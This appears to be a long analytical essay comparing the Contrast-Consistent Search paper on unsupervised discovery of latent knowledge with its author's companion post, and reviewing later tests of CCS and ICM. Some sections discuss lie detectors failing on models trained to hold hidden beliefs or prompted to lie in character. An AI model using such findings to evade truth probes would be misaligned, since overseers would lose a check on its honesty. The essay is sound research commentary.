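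The paper's main table doesn't show how often CCS fails, because it averages over datasets and prompts. GPT-J's average of 61.7%, for example, could come from ten datasets near 62%, or from six at 50% and four at about 79%, a difference that would matter to anyone hoping to use the method. The appendix plots accuracy for individual datasets, but the text doesn't point out failures there.

The paper offers little evidence for or against the caveat about autoregressive models, because GPT-J is the only autoregressive model it covers. CCS and the supervised probe both have their lowest averages on GPT-J (78.0% for the supervised probe), so there may be less for a linear probe to find in that model. CCS trails the supervised probe by 16.3 points on GPT-J, which is less than the 17.7 points on RoBERTa, a model that isn't autoregressive. Burns may have had more detailed results in mind.

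If he is right, the caveat matters more than its place in a list of fixable problems suggests, because GPT-n is a next-token predictor like GPT-J, while most of the paper's evidence comes from models with encoders.

### What Burns thinks the paper does show

The list of positive claims is shorter. First, Burns thinks the paper shows that one can classify examples as true or false with "surprisingly high accuracy" from activations alone, without human supervision. The paper's results support this, except that it uses test labels to decide which side is "true". Burns says he was surprised because he hadn't been sure this was possible "better than random chance". But as Chan pointed out, no probe can score below chance under the paper's scoring rule, so the relevant measure is how far CCS scores above 50%.

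Burns also thinks the paper shows that CCS works in some cases where the model's outputs are unreliable, for example "when we prompt a model to output false text". He infers that CCS does more than recover what the model says. He leaves out the paper's footnote, which reports that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. His inference still mostly holds, because if a model's answers get worse and those of CCS don't, CCS isn't just copying the answers, whatever made them worse. The footnote casts more doubt on the description of the test, since the prefix used in it may only have confused the model.

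The prefix substantially misled only UnifiedQA, so Burns's wording in the post ("a model" and "some cases") is more careful than "models" in the paper's abstract. Burns also repeats that he would like better tests, such as one in which models lie more explicitly.

In the post, Burns also writes that if future models represent their beliefs in the way current ones represent truth-like features, CCS "has a chance" of finding them "without being biased" toward what a human would say. The paper doesn't make this claim, and its experiments don't test it. A test would need questions on which the model's beliefs differ from what a human would say. The argument for the absence of bias is that CCS uses no human labels. This is a fact about the method's design rather than a finding, and it doesn't rule out other sources of bias. For example, CCS favors high-variance directions, so it would tend to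 find human opinion if that varied more than the model's own belief.

### Caveats that only the paper contains

Besides the footnote on the prefix, "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" includes several facts about the method that are missing from the post. One is that Burns and colleagues use the test labels to choose the sign of the probe, though the post describes the approach as "totally unsupervised".

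The paper also reports that simple clustering is nearly as accurate as CCS, which weakens the case for the consistency loss. In the post, Burns gives logical consistency as one of his main reasons to think the search for truth can succeed, and mentions clustering as a working alternative only in the comments.

In another footnote to the paper, the researchers describe subtracting separate averages from the representations of the "Yes" and "No" texts as "important for CCS to work at all". The post doesn't mention this step.

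The paper also includes more detail than the post about overlap between training and test data. Burns and colleagues explain why they exclude T0 from the averages, and they disclose in the appendix that UnifiedQA was also trained on BoolQ, one of the ten test datasets. They don't expect this to make an important difference, which seems plausible since only one dataset is affected. However, the paper's most striking result, the one with the misleading prefix, comes from UnifiedQA.

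The paper is more specific than the post about future work. It lists adjusting the probe's probabilities to match how often it is right, extending the method beyond yes–no questions, and handling questions without clear-cut answers. In the post, Burns limits his claim to a "QA-style format" but otherwise says only that there is a lot of "low-hanging fruit".

| Point | Paper | Post |
|---|---|---|
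| The probe may track what a human would say | Absent | Stated and discussed at length |
| Current models may lack meaningful beliefs | Only hinted at by quotation marks | Stated |
| No test of superhuman knowledge | Apparent from the datasets | Stated |
| Accuracy is sometimes at chance | "Improving its reliability" is future work | Stated |
| CCS may be less consistent in autoregressive models | Absent | Stated |
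| The model must actually evaluate the statement | Stated | Discussed at length |
| No test on deceptive models | Stated | Stated |
| A prefix with correct answers has a similar effect | Footnote and appendix | Absent |
| Test labels decide which side is "true" | One sentence | Absent |
| Clustering is nearly as accurate | Presented as a finding | Absent, except in the comments |
| CCS depends on subtracting the averages | Footnote | Absent |
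| Some models trained on test datasets | Main text and appendix | Absent |
| Accuracy compared with zero-shot | 4 points higher on average | "Competitive", with no figures |

### "An initial step" and "unsupervised mind reading"

Neither text is consistently more cautious. In the abstract, Burns and colleagues call their results "an initial step" toward discovering what language models know. In the post, Burns likens classifying statements from unlabeled activations to "unsupervised mind reading", though he says the comparison is a loose one. Readers will probably remember the image better than the hedge. Mind reading also suggests access to beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with his own list, where he had just written that the paper doesn't show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense.

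The same difference appears in how the texts sum up the research direction. The paper's conclusion calls unsupervised methods "tractable and underexplored", while Burns calls them "surprisingly powerful and underexplored" in the post. "Tractable" seems the better description of a method with an average accuracy of 71%. Burns also calls the intuition that such methods are hopeless "basically incorrect", which the commenter, apparently Christiano, considered "kind of an overstatement".

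On other points, the paper's wording is stronger. The paper says CCS "outperforms" zero-shot prompting, while the post calls it "competitive", which is a fair description because the average lead comes largely from one model. The paper's headings refer to "a task-agnostic representation of truth" and to truth as "a salient feature", while Burns usually writes "truth-like" in the post. If his guess that current models represent only something like human opinion is right, the paper's headings name the wrong feature, though its accuracy figures could all still be correct.

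### What a reader of only one text would get wrong

Someone who read only the paper would probably think that the main alternative to CCS finding truth is that it copies the model's output. The paper has reasonable evidence against copying, so this reader might conclude that CCS finds what the model knows and could correct misconceptions the model has learned from people. The experiments give no reason to expect this. The reader might also assume that CCS works about equally well on all kinds of language models. They would not learn that its inventor considered the published version of CCS unlikely to find a superhuman model's beliefs.

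Someone who read only the post would have a better idea of what CCS might be finding, but a worse idea of how it works and how strong the evidence is. The post's phrase "surprisingly high accuracy" could mean 90% as easily as 71%. The reader would probably also give logical consistency too much credit for the results, and so be too confident in Burns's plan to find a model's beliefs by adding more unsupervised constraints. But they would also miss some of the best results, such as that probes transfer between unrelated tasks and that CCS is less sensitive to wording.

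People who read only the paper will find their mistake harder to correct than people who read only the post. The post links to the paper, which has the figures and footnotes the post leaves out. But readers can't tell from the paper's tables that a probe for human opinion would have produced much the same numbers.

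## Did later tests bear out the claims of the two texts?

Burns and colleagues attribute the accuracy of CCS to the logic of negation, which they expect few features of a model other than truth to follow. The post relies on the same idea, because Burns hopes to identify truth by adding further consistency properties. If the explanation is right, methods without the consistency loss should do clearly worse than CCS, and CCS shouldn't settle on irrelevant features of a text, but neither prediction held up in later tests.

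### How much does the consistency loss contribute?

In 2023, the AI researcher Scott Emmons argued that nearly all of the method's accuracy comes from contrast pairs and very little from the new loss function. The ICLR paper already contained the evidence for this. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* cites his observation that clustering is about 97–98% as accurate as CCS. That ratio makes the methods look closer than they are, because guessing already gets 50%. If we count only the accuracy above 50%, clustering achieved 91–93% of what CCS did, or about 95% with the higher clustering scores in the ICLR paper's 2024 version.

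In a write-up of its own follow-up project, EleutherAI showed why clustering can do so well without a consistency loss. Let A be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and B the score of the matching "No" text. The simpler clustering method picks the direction with the largest variance of A − B, and

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is negative when A tends to be high while B is low. Suppose all the scores are 1 or −1, equally often. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 if the two texts in a pair always have opposite scores, 2 if their scores are unrelated, and 0 if their scores are identical. Clustering therefore favors opposite scores too. Its success shows only that one can exploit negation without the paper's loss, not that negation is irrelevant.

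In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Hugo Fry and colleagues looked more closely at what the loss does. CCS answers "Yes" when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The function σ always increases, so this happens when θ · φ⁺ + b is larger than θ · φ⁻ + b. The constant b cancels, which leaves

θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0.

So the answer depends only on the difference between the two lists of activations. This weakens Emmons's suggestion that CCS's small lead over clustering might come from the constant, which clustering lacks. The constant can affect which weights training produces, but once the weights are fixed it never changes an answer.

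Fry and colleagues then built a loss that uses no probabilities:

L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

Here σ_d² measures how far apart the two texts in a pair lie along the probe's direction, σ_m² measures how far their midpoint lies from zero, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two. This loss gave directions similar to those of CCS at one value of λ and higher accuracy than CCS at another. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five datasets. GPT-Neo, like GPT-J, produces text one token at a time.

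| Activations | CCS | New loss, best λ | Top principal component | Random probes | Probes with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

Fry and colleagues chose λ with the help of labels, so the 75.6% is not a fully unsupervised result. The top principal component needs no such choice, and it beat CCS on three of the four sets of activations. On GPT-Neo, CCS did slightly worse than probes with random weights. That fits Burns's warning, which appears in the post but not in the paper, that CCS may work less consistently in autoregressive models.

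The same study found that CCS's outputs are unreliable as probabilities. On BoolQ, the probe's outputs were much more confident for UnifiedQA's encoder than for its decoder, but its accuracy was only 52.3% on the encoder, compared with 97.8% on the decoder. The paper had listed calibrating the probabilities as future work, but readers might not have expected confidence to be this misleading.

EleutherAI tested the value of negation directly. Its method, VINC-S, scores each direction by a weighted sum of four terms: how much the activations vary along it, whether paraphrases get the same score, whether negations get opposite scores, and how well it separates labeled examples. The team used the "quirky" models that make errors when the prompt mentions Bob and answer truthfully when it mentions Alice. They trained probes on easy questions in prompts that mention Alice and tested them on harder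 questions in prompts that mention Bob. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648. All of them included the variance term and left out the negation term. Simple clustering, which weights variance and negation equally, reached 0.611, and the difference between the average activations of true and false examples reached 0.63. EleutherAI concluded that the negation term was harmful in this comparison, though all the differences were small and the contrast pairs were unlike the text used to fine-tune the models.

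The paper's practical claim that one can often find an accurate direction without training labels holds up in these tests, but its explanation mostly does not. The paper included clustering results that count against this explanation, but the post did not.

### Why any feature can have a perfect loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proved that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can achieve as low a CCS loss as sorting them by truth.

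Their first theorem starts from an arbitrary rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged answer is h. To prove this, one only has to insert the definitions:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

For example, let h be 1 if the question contains a digit and 0 otherwise.

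| Question | Correct answer | Contains a digit | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are whales fish? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe answers "Yes" to every question that contains a digit and gets two of the four questions right. A probe that got all four right would have the same loss. With n questions there are 2ⁿ possible rules, and a probe can fit each one perfectly.

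A probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the probabilities in between, using the symmetric version of the confidence loss. Replacing both probabilities in a pair with one minus their value changes the answer but not the loss. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" while the loss stays at 0.02. Making this replacement only for selected questions can therefore turn any probe into any classifier without changing the loss.

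A commenter under Burns's post had made a related point with a toy model. The theorems are more general, but they show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, they don't show that a weighted sum of real activations can express these probes or that training would find them. A linear probe that detected only digits would give both texts in a pair the same probability, which has a high loss. To get the numbers in the table, the probe needs an activation that depends on the digit and the answer word together, and only experiments can show whether models have such activations.

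### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested it with film reviews from IMDb and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They added a random word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. They then trained each unsupervised method from 50 random starts.

The methods classified the reviews well until "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the end of each prompt. Accuracy then fell to 50%, and the clustering methods sorted the prompts by which word they ended in. CCS sorted them perfectly by that word from a substantial number of its random starts, but not from others.

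Subtracting the averages, which is supposed to remove the effect of the answer word, may help cause this. Suppose one activation is 3 after "positive" and −3 after "negative" when the prompt ends in "Banana", but only 1 and −1 when it ends in "Shed". The average is then 2 across the "positive" texts and −2 across the "negative" texts.

| Text | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
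| "positive", Banana | 3 | 1 |
| "negative", Banana | −3 | −1 |
| "positive", Shed | 1 | −1 |
| "negative", Shed | −1 | 1 |

After the subtraction, the activation has opposite values for the two texts in each pair, and its sign depends on the last word. A large weight on this one activation is enough to give a probe almost no loss, even though the probe has learned nothing about the review. This is only an example, and the experiments don't show that Chinchilla works this way.

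The researchers also tried a more natural distraction than putting "Banana" at the end of half the questions. They told the model that Alice is an expert at judging film reviews and that everyone copies her answers. After each review they inserted her opinion, positive or negative at random. All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was harder to distract, and the researchers had to state the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

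A footnote in the study mentions that the probes may have detected a repeated word rather than Alice's beliefs. When Alice thinks a review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" repeats her word and the other text doesn't, so a feature for "the same word twice" would give the same results.

A third experiment avoids this problem because the prompt never states Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to choose the topic of a text from DBpedia. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she gets those wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. CCS was less reliable on this test than the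 other unsupervised methods, which mostly stayed accurate.

Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods found something else.

Burns had warned of part of this in the post, where he wrote that a method like CCS might find "what a human would say", which is similar to a character's opinion. But he expected only a few such features, whereas Farquhar and colleagues think a model of internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They also expect stricter consistency rules to exclude "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated person, which can be consistent too. The paper contains no warning about characters, and neither text mentions that a meaningless word could lead CCS away from the truth.

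### Negated sentences and changes to the prompt

The ICLR paper reports that probes transfer between tasks and that CCS is less sensitive to wording than the model's own answers. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a more basic kind of transfer, to sentences containing "not". Their detailed figures are for small neural networks trained with labels, following an earlier method by Azaria and Mitchell. These figures don't measure CCS, but they are still useful because labels should make the task easier.

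The researchers trained these probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, using statements such as "Rome is the name of a country". On scientific facts that weren't in the training data, accuracy was 81–83% depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, so the word seems to have had some effect on these probes, but not enough. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

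Levinstein and Herrmann report that CCS also fails to generalize "in very basic ways". According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. They also argue that consistency alone can't identify truth, which Farquhar and colleagues later proved for the CCS loss. These findings weaken the claim in the ICLR paper's heading about a "task-agnostic representation of truth". The paper's ten datasets vary in subject, but Burns and colleagues didn't test whether a probe still works on negated versions of the statements, and they didn't warn that it might not.

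The evidence on wording is more mixed. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor under the default prompt and higher when the prompt included instructions for literal reading and careful research, with or without a fictional Professor Smith to follow them. Differences were less systematic in other models. The paper's finding was about average sensitivity across ordinary templates, so these results don't contradict it, but someone using CCS without labels would have to choose a prompt without knowing which one works.

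Fabien Roger, who wrote the follow-up post *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, tried adding words after the answer. With UnifiedQA this made no difference. With GPT-J, a suffix such as "That's right!" sharply lowered the accuracy of CCS on the last layer, while a probe trained with labels still did well. Using activations from eight layers earlier helped. A plausible reason for the drop is that the last layer of a next-token predictor mostly contains information about the next token, which depends less on whether the answer was correct after "That's right!" has been added.

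According to EleutherAI, the effectiveness of CCS can also be "highly variable across different runs, datasets, and models", so getting a good probe may take many attempts. The paper addresses this by keeping the run with the lowest loss. The theorems imply that this isn't enough in general, because an irrelevant feature can have an equally low loss. Of the two texts, only the post plainly warned that CCS sometimes fails.

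### Twenty directions or one truth?

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. These experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, but only on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so they show CCS under favorable conditions. Some results support the paper. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. Where accuracy was high, probes trained from different random starts pointed in roughly the same direction.

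Random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. This is a fair point about those datasets, but it is less reassuring for the harder ones, where CCS itself is often nearer 70%.

Roger then trained a CCS probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this twenty times. Average accuracy fell only slightly; on UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, because combinations of good directions are often good too. In the post, Burns had usually imagined one to three.

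Burns objected that twenty directions needn't be twenty different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many directions will separate them, and all will give much the same answers. Two probes that are each right on 91% of yes–no questions can differ on at most 18% of them, so the probes couldn't have differed much on these datasets. But Burns's plan depends on questions whose answers nobody knows, and the same probes might differ much more often on those.

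Roger also found that removing the direction between the average true statement and the average false statement reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally one truth-like direction. A commenter replied that the result may come from geometry, because a linear classifier will usually struggle to separate two clouds of points that have been shifted until their averages coincide, whatever the points represent. I would be wary of using either test to count features.

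Roger's measurements of the loss are harder to dispute. On test questions, the loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a probe can get by giving every text the same probability. The CCS probes often judged both "Yes" and "No" to be true, or both false, and still got the answer right because the correct one had the higher probability. So CCS can be accurate on new questions without being consistent, which is odd for a method that is supposed to work through consistency. The paper's opening figure doesn't show this inconsistency because it uses training data.

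### Models that lie or play a role

Both the paper and the post acknowledge that nobody had tested CCS on deceptive models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides the most encouraging later evidence. Its supervised and unsupervised middle-layer probes generalized well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones and from easy questions to hard ones.

Newer work suggests that this doesn't extend to all kinds of falsehood. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which read activations. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The paper also tested them on 13 models that had been trained to hold hidden beliefs and whose written reasoning confirmed that they did. Both activation probes did much worse on these models, as did a classifier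 based on output probabilities. Only the detector that read the written reasoning did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

Role-play causes similar trouble for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and had people review the 8,916 responses. They tested eight probes from earlier work. Many failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt. A probe can score well by learning to recognize prompts that usually accompany lies, but this doesn't help it separate true answers from false ones given under the same prompt.

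These are not tests of CCS, but they show that supervision doesn't solve the problem either, which makes the worry about Alice seem less specific to one unsupervised method. The paper's remark that CCS "may still be able to detect" lying remains unconfirmed. The decision in the post not to claim that CCS can separate a model's beliefs from someone else's has held up better.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

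The post makes the broader claim that unsupervised methods are "surprisingly powerful and underexplored". The best support for this claim comes from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a different algorithm that Burns also worked on. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM, which has a language model label a dataset and then trains the model on its own labels.

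ICM looks for labels that predict one another. Suppose a model sees the claims "3+4=7" and "5+5=8", labeled true and false, and must label "5+5=10". The two labels suggest that "true" means arithmetically correct, so the model should find "true" likely here. With random labels, it would have no pattern to follow. For labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions.

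P is the probability the model gives to a label, and α sets how much mutual predictability counts. Three labels with probability 0.9 together contribute 3 × log 0.9, or about −0.3, while three with probability 0.5 contribute about −2.1, so the first set scores higher. The contradictions are simple ones, where two different answers to the same sum are both labeled right, or response A is labeled better than B and B better than A.

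ICM can't try every possible labeling because there are too many. It starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as they appear. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. This helps it recover from bad early labels. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

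CCS applies a probe to the model's activations without changing the model, while ICM uses the model's output probabilities and then changes the model. Wen and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two ways of naming the groups.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
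|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognizing correct answers despite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Each Alpaca label came from a single human annotator, which may be why ICM could beat them. ICM's results were so good that the researchers suspected a mistake, so they reran the experiments with the labels deleted from the file. One researcher also replicated the findings with separate code.

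This is strong evidence that unsupervised methods can be powerful, and CCS looks weak by comparison. But the two methods differ in more than their ideas about truth, since ICM could adjust the whole model while CCS could adjust only a probe. ICM's results also don't support the paper's emphasis on negation. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. The rule was crucial on Alpaca, but mainly because it stopped the algorithm from giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of ICM's success.

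ICM also departs from the post by relying on the model's outputs, which Burns wanted to avoid because they could repeat human mistakes. Its high score on TruthfulQA shows that it can avoid popular errors. The reference answers come from informed people, so the score doesn't show whether ICM can avoid errors that experts share.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why methods like this can work. It treats coherence, the joint probability of all the model's answers, as a preference for labelings that are simple given what the model learned in pretraining. The method succeeds when pretraining gave the model a good approximation of the process that produced the data. If pretraining taught the model a coherent mistake, this account gives no reason to expect coherence to remove it.

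### A task that people do badly

Wen and colleagues have also come closest so far to testing questions people can't answer. They gave their models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the right answers were known. Five human annotators got 60% right on 100 test pairs. ICM got about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels.

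If ICM had found "what a human would say", it should have scored nearer 60%. It evidently found something better on this task, which is the result Burns's plan needs. I think this is the best piece of evidence for the post's optimism. Still, the pretraining text contains many examples of how men and women write, and probably far fewer of people guessing an author's gender from a blog post. Training on that text would have done little to make the model represent the human guess prominently. On a question about medicine or politics, human opinion would appear throughout the training data.

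The researchers used a deliberately unfair task to show where ICM fails. They decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, didn't tell the model this, and asked it to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. It can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, and people have to describe the task well enough for the right concept to stand out.

The results for chat assistants were more modest with a stronger model. In the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons with a similar one trained on human labels. Both were far behind the publicly released Haiku, which had much more training. In the revised version, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants were equal on average. The unsupervised one was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. With 5,000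 human labels, the human-supervised reward model (the model that scores an assistant's responses during training) was better on average than the one trained with ICM. "Match" is therefore a safer summary of these results than "outperform". The Anthropic models that judged the assistants had also been trained partly on human labels.

### Tests under harder conditions

Most of these successes come from datasets that suit unsupervised methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that suit these methods less well. Roger, who ran the earlier tests on random directions, is a coauthor. They tested CCS, clustering, several kinds of prompting, and probes trained on easy labeled questions, all on Llama 3.1 models. They did not run ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute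 and produces labels of similar accuracy.

They first added distractions to the school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the performance of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced performance by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits the view that unsupervised methods pick up whatever is most prominent, since another person's opinion is evidently quite prominent.

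A more natural example used statements from a fact-checking website, with no distracting word inserted. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. A person using CCS to check political claims could get two well-separated clusters and not realize that they represented left and right rather than true and false.

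Datasets in real use may also be lopsided, whereas Burns and colleagues balanced theirs. If nearly every proposed answer is correct, subtracting the averages should remove much of the information about truth. As expected, CCS did significantly worse when all the solutions in its training set were correct. But it did about as well as usual, or better, when all of them were wrong, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. In a second test, the methods had to recognize malicious computer commands after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No method that used those sets got above an AUROC of 0.75.

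The last challenge mixed mathematics with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, but all were about as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. This is a problem for the post's "I don't know" test, which relies on differences in confidence to identify the model's beliefs.

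Combining several probes, or adding some easy labeled questions, sometimes helped, but not reliably. The results don't rule out better methods, and some of the datasets are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. They found these failures only because they had labels to check against. Burns wants unsupervised methods for questions that have no such labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail on those questions without anyone noticing.

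## How have later readers judged and used the paper and the post?

CCS impressed alignment researchers as soon as it came out, before other groups had time to test it. In the review mentioned earlier, Lawrence Chan recalled that OpenAI's alignment team "was very excited about the paper" and that Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "Very Dignified Work!" Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, was probably alluding to his post earlier in 2022 about "death with dignity", in which humanity earns dignity by improving even slim odds of survival. So he was praising the attempt without necessarily expecting the method to work.

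### The first weeks

The early reader with reservations about the paper was Robert_AIZI, according to LessWrong's index of writing on ELK. He was a blogger who copied his articles to LessWrong, and the article containing his reservations is dated 27 December 2022. In an article earlier that month, he had explained CCS as exciting news about ELK. He wrote that a full solution to ELK "approximately solves AI safety", because people could ask an AI system whether it was planning to kill them. He found CCS interesting mainly because it worked in a new way, and thought it would have been just as interesting if it had not beaten zero-shot accuracy.

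A commenter replied that asking about plans would miss any harm the system never thinks about, just as people step on bugs without planning to. One could ask instead whether an action will hurt anyone. But then the system must work out the answer when it reads the question, and Burns considered it an open problem whether GPT-n would do that.

The second article was less enthusiastic. Besides criticizing the low accuracy and the weak test of misleading prompts, Robert_AIZI doubted that a model would contain only a few truth-like features. GPT models are good at role-play, so he expected them to contain hundreds of viewpoints that overlap and disagree in complicated ways, such as those of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman "banal liberal". He acknowledged that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted to see an experiment that tested this.

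He also noticed that subtracting the averages might not hide which answer a text ends in. Suppose an activation is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", but has the wrong sign in a random 5% of texts. Its average is then 0.9 for "Yes" texts and −0.9 for "No" texts.

| Text | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", 95% of cases | 1 | 0.1 |
| "Yes", 5% of cases | −1 | −1.9 |
| "No", 95% of cases | −1 | −0.1 |
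| "No", 5% of cases | 1 | 1.9 |

The sign still matches the answer word in 95% of texts. A probe with a large weight on this activation would classify nearly every "Yes" text as true and nearly every "No" text as false. If the errors in the two texts of a pair are independent, the probe's average loss is about 0.14, lower than the 0.2 a probe can get by giving every text the same probability, even though it has learned nothing about the questions.

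Robert_AIZI asked Burns about this by email and was satisfied with his answer that "it also empirically just seems like the method works" rather than finding strange features of this kind. The answer was fair for the datasets in the paper, since a probe that detected only the answer word would have scored about 50% on them. It did not show that the method would work on other datasets, and a year later the experiments with "Banana" and "Shed" showed that CCS can find a meaningless feature.

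Under Burns's post, one commenter said the section on scaling to GPT-n made them more optimistic. Another liked the overall strategy but couldn't follow the description of the experiment, and had to check the paper's appendix and ask a friend what it meant, mechanically, to answer a question with both "yes" and "no". One comment reproduces the paper's entire method section, including the sentence about using test labels to decide which group is "true", so people who read that far could learn some of what Burns had left out.

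### Chan's review of both texts

Chan reviewed the post in January 2024 for LessWrong's review of 2022, because nobody else had. Chan spent about eight hours on the review, half of them rereading the paper and earlier work. The review covers the paper more than the post. Chan warned readers about not being a specialist in linear probing and about relying mainly on other people's experiments.

Chan found the post "substantially more nuanced" than the paper, and particularly liked Burns's list of what the paper does and doesn't show, which Chan thought represented the evidence accurately, without overhyping or downplaying it. Chan wanted more academic AI safety researchers to publish such companion posts.

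Chan's verdict on the paper was more mixed. Chan had expected the method to fail, was "pleasantly surprised", and concluded that researchers should try the simplest thing even when it seems doomed. Chan also thought the paper made a good case for studying ELK in ordinary cases instead of the worst case, but guessed that language models contain no single "truth" vector. By the time of the review, CCS in its original form no longer seemed to Chan a particularly promising way to find out what a model knows.

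Chan also called the paper "somewhat misleading in its presentation", because the abstract and introduction suggest that logical consistency drives the results, while Chan was reasonably confident that contrast pairs account for most of them. Chan also objected to the use of test labels to name the groups. Chan at first thought a later section of the paper solved this problem, and puzzled over its numbers for about five minutes before noticing that they were about something else. If a reviewer looking for the answer could get this wrong, the one sentence about it in the method section was probably not enough.

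Chan's praise of the post seems right about future models, which Burns discusses much more carefully there than in the paper. It is too generous about the experiments, because the post has no accuracy figures and doesn't mention that clustering does nearly as well. Chan also credits Burns with warning that CCS may pick up prominent features other than truth. Burns warned that CCS may pick up what a human would say, mainly in future models, while Chan's example was that in current models it may detect which answer is the positive one, much as Robert_AIZI had feared.

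Chan's recommendation also depends on people reading both texts, as Chan did. The post's good caveats do little for someone who finds the paper through an academic search, and the post could not replace the paper for readers who wanted to know how well CCS worked.

### Did people overrate the results?

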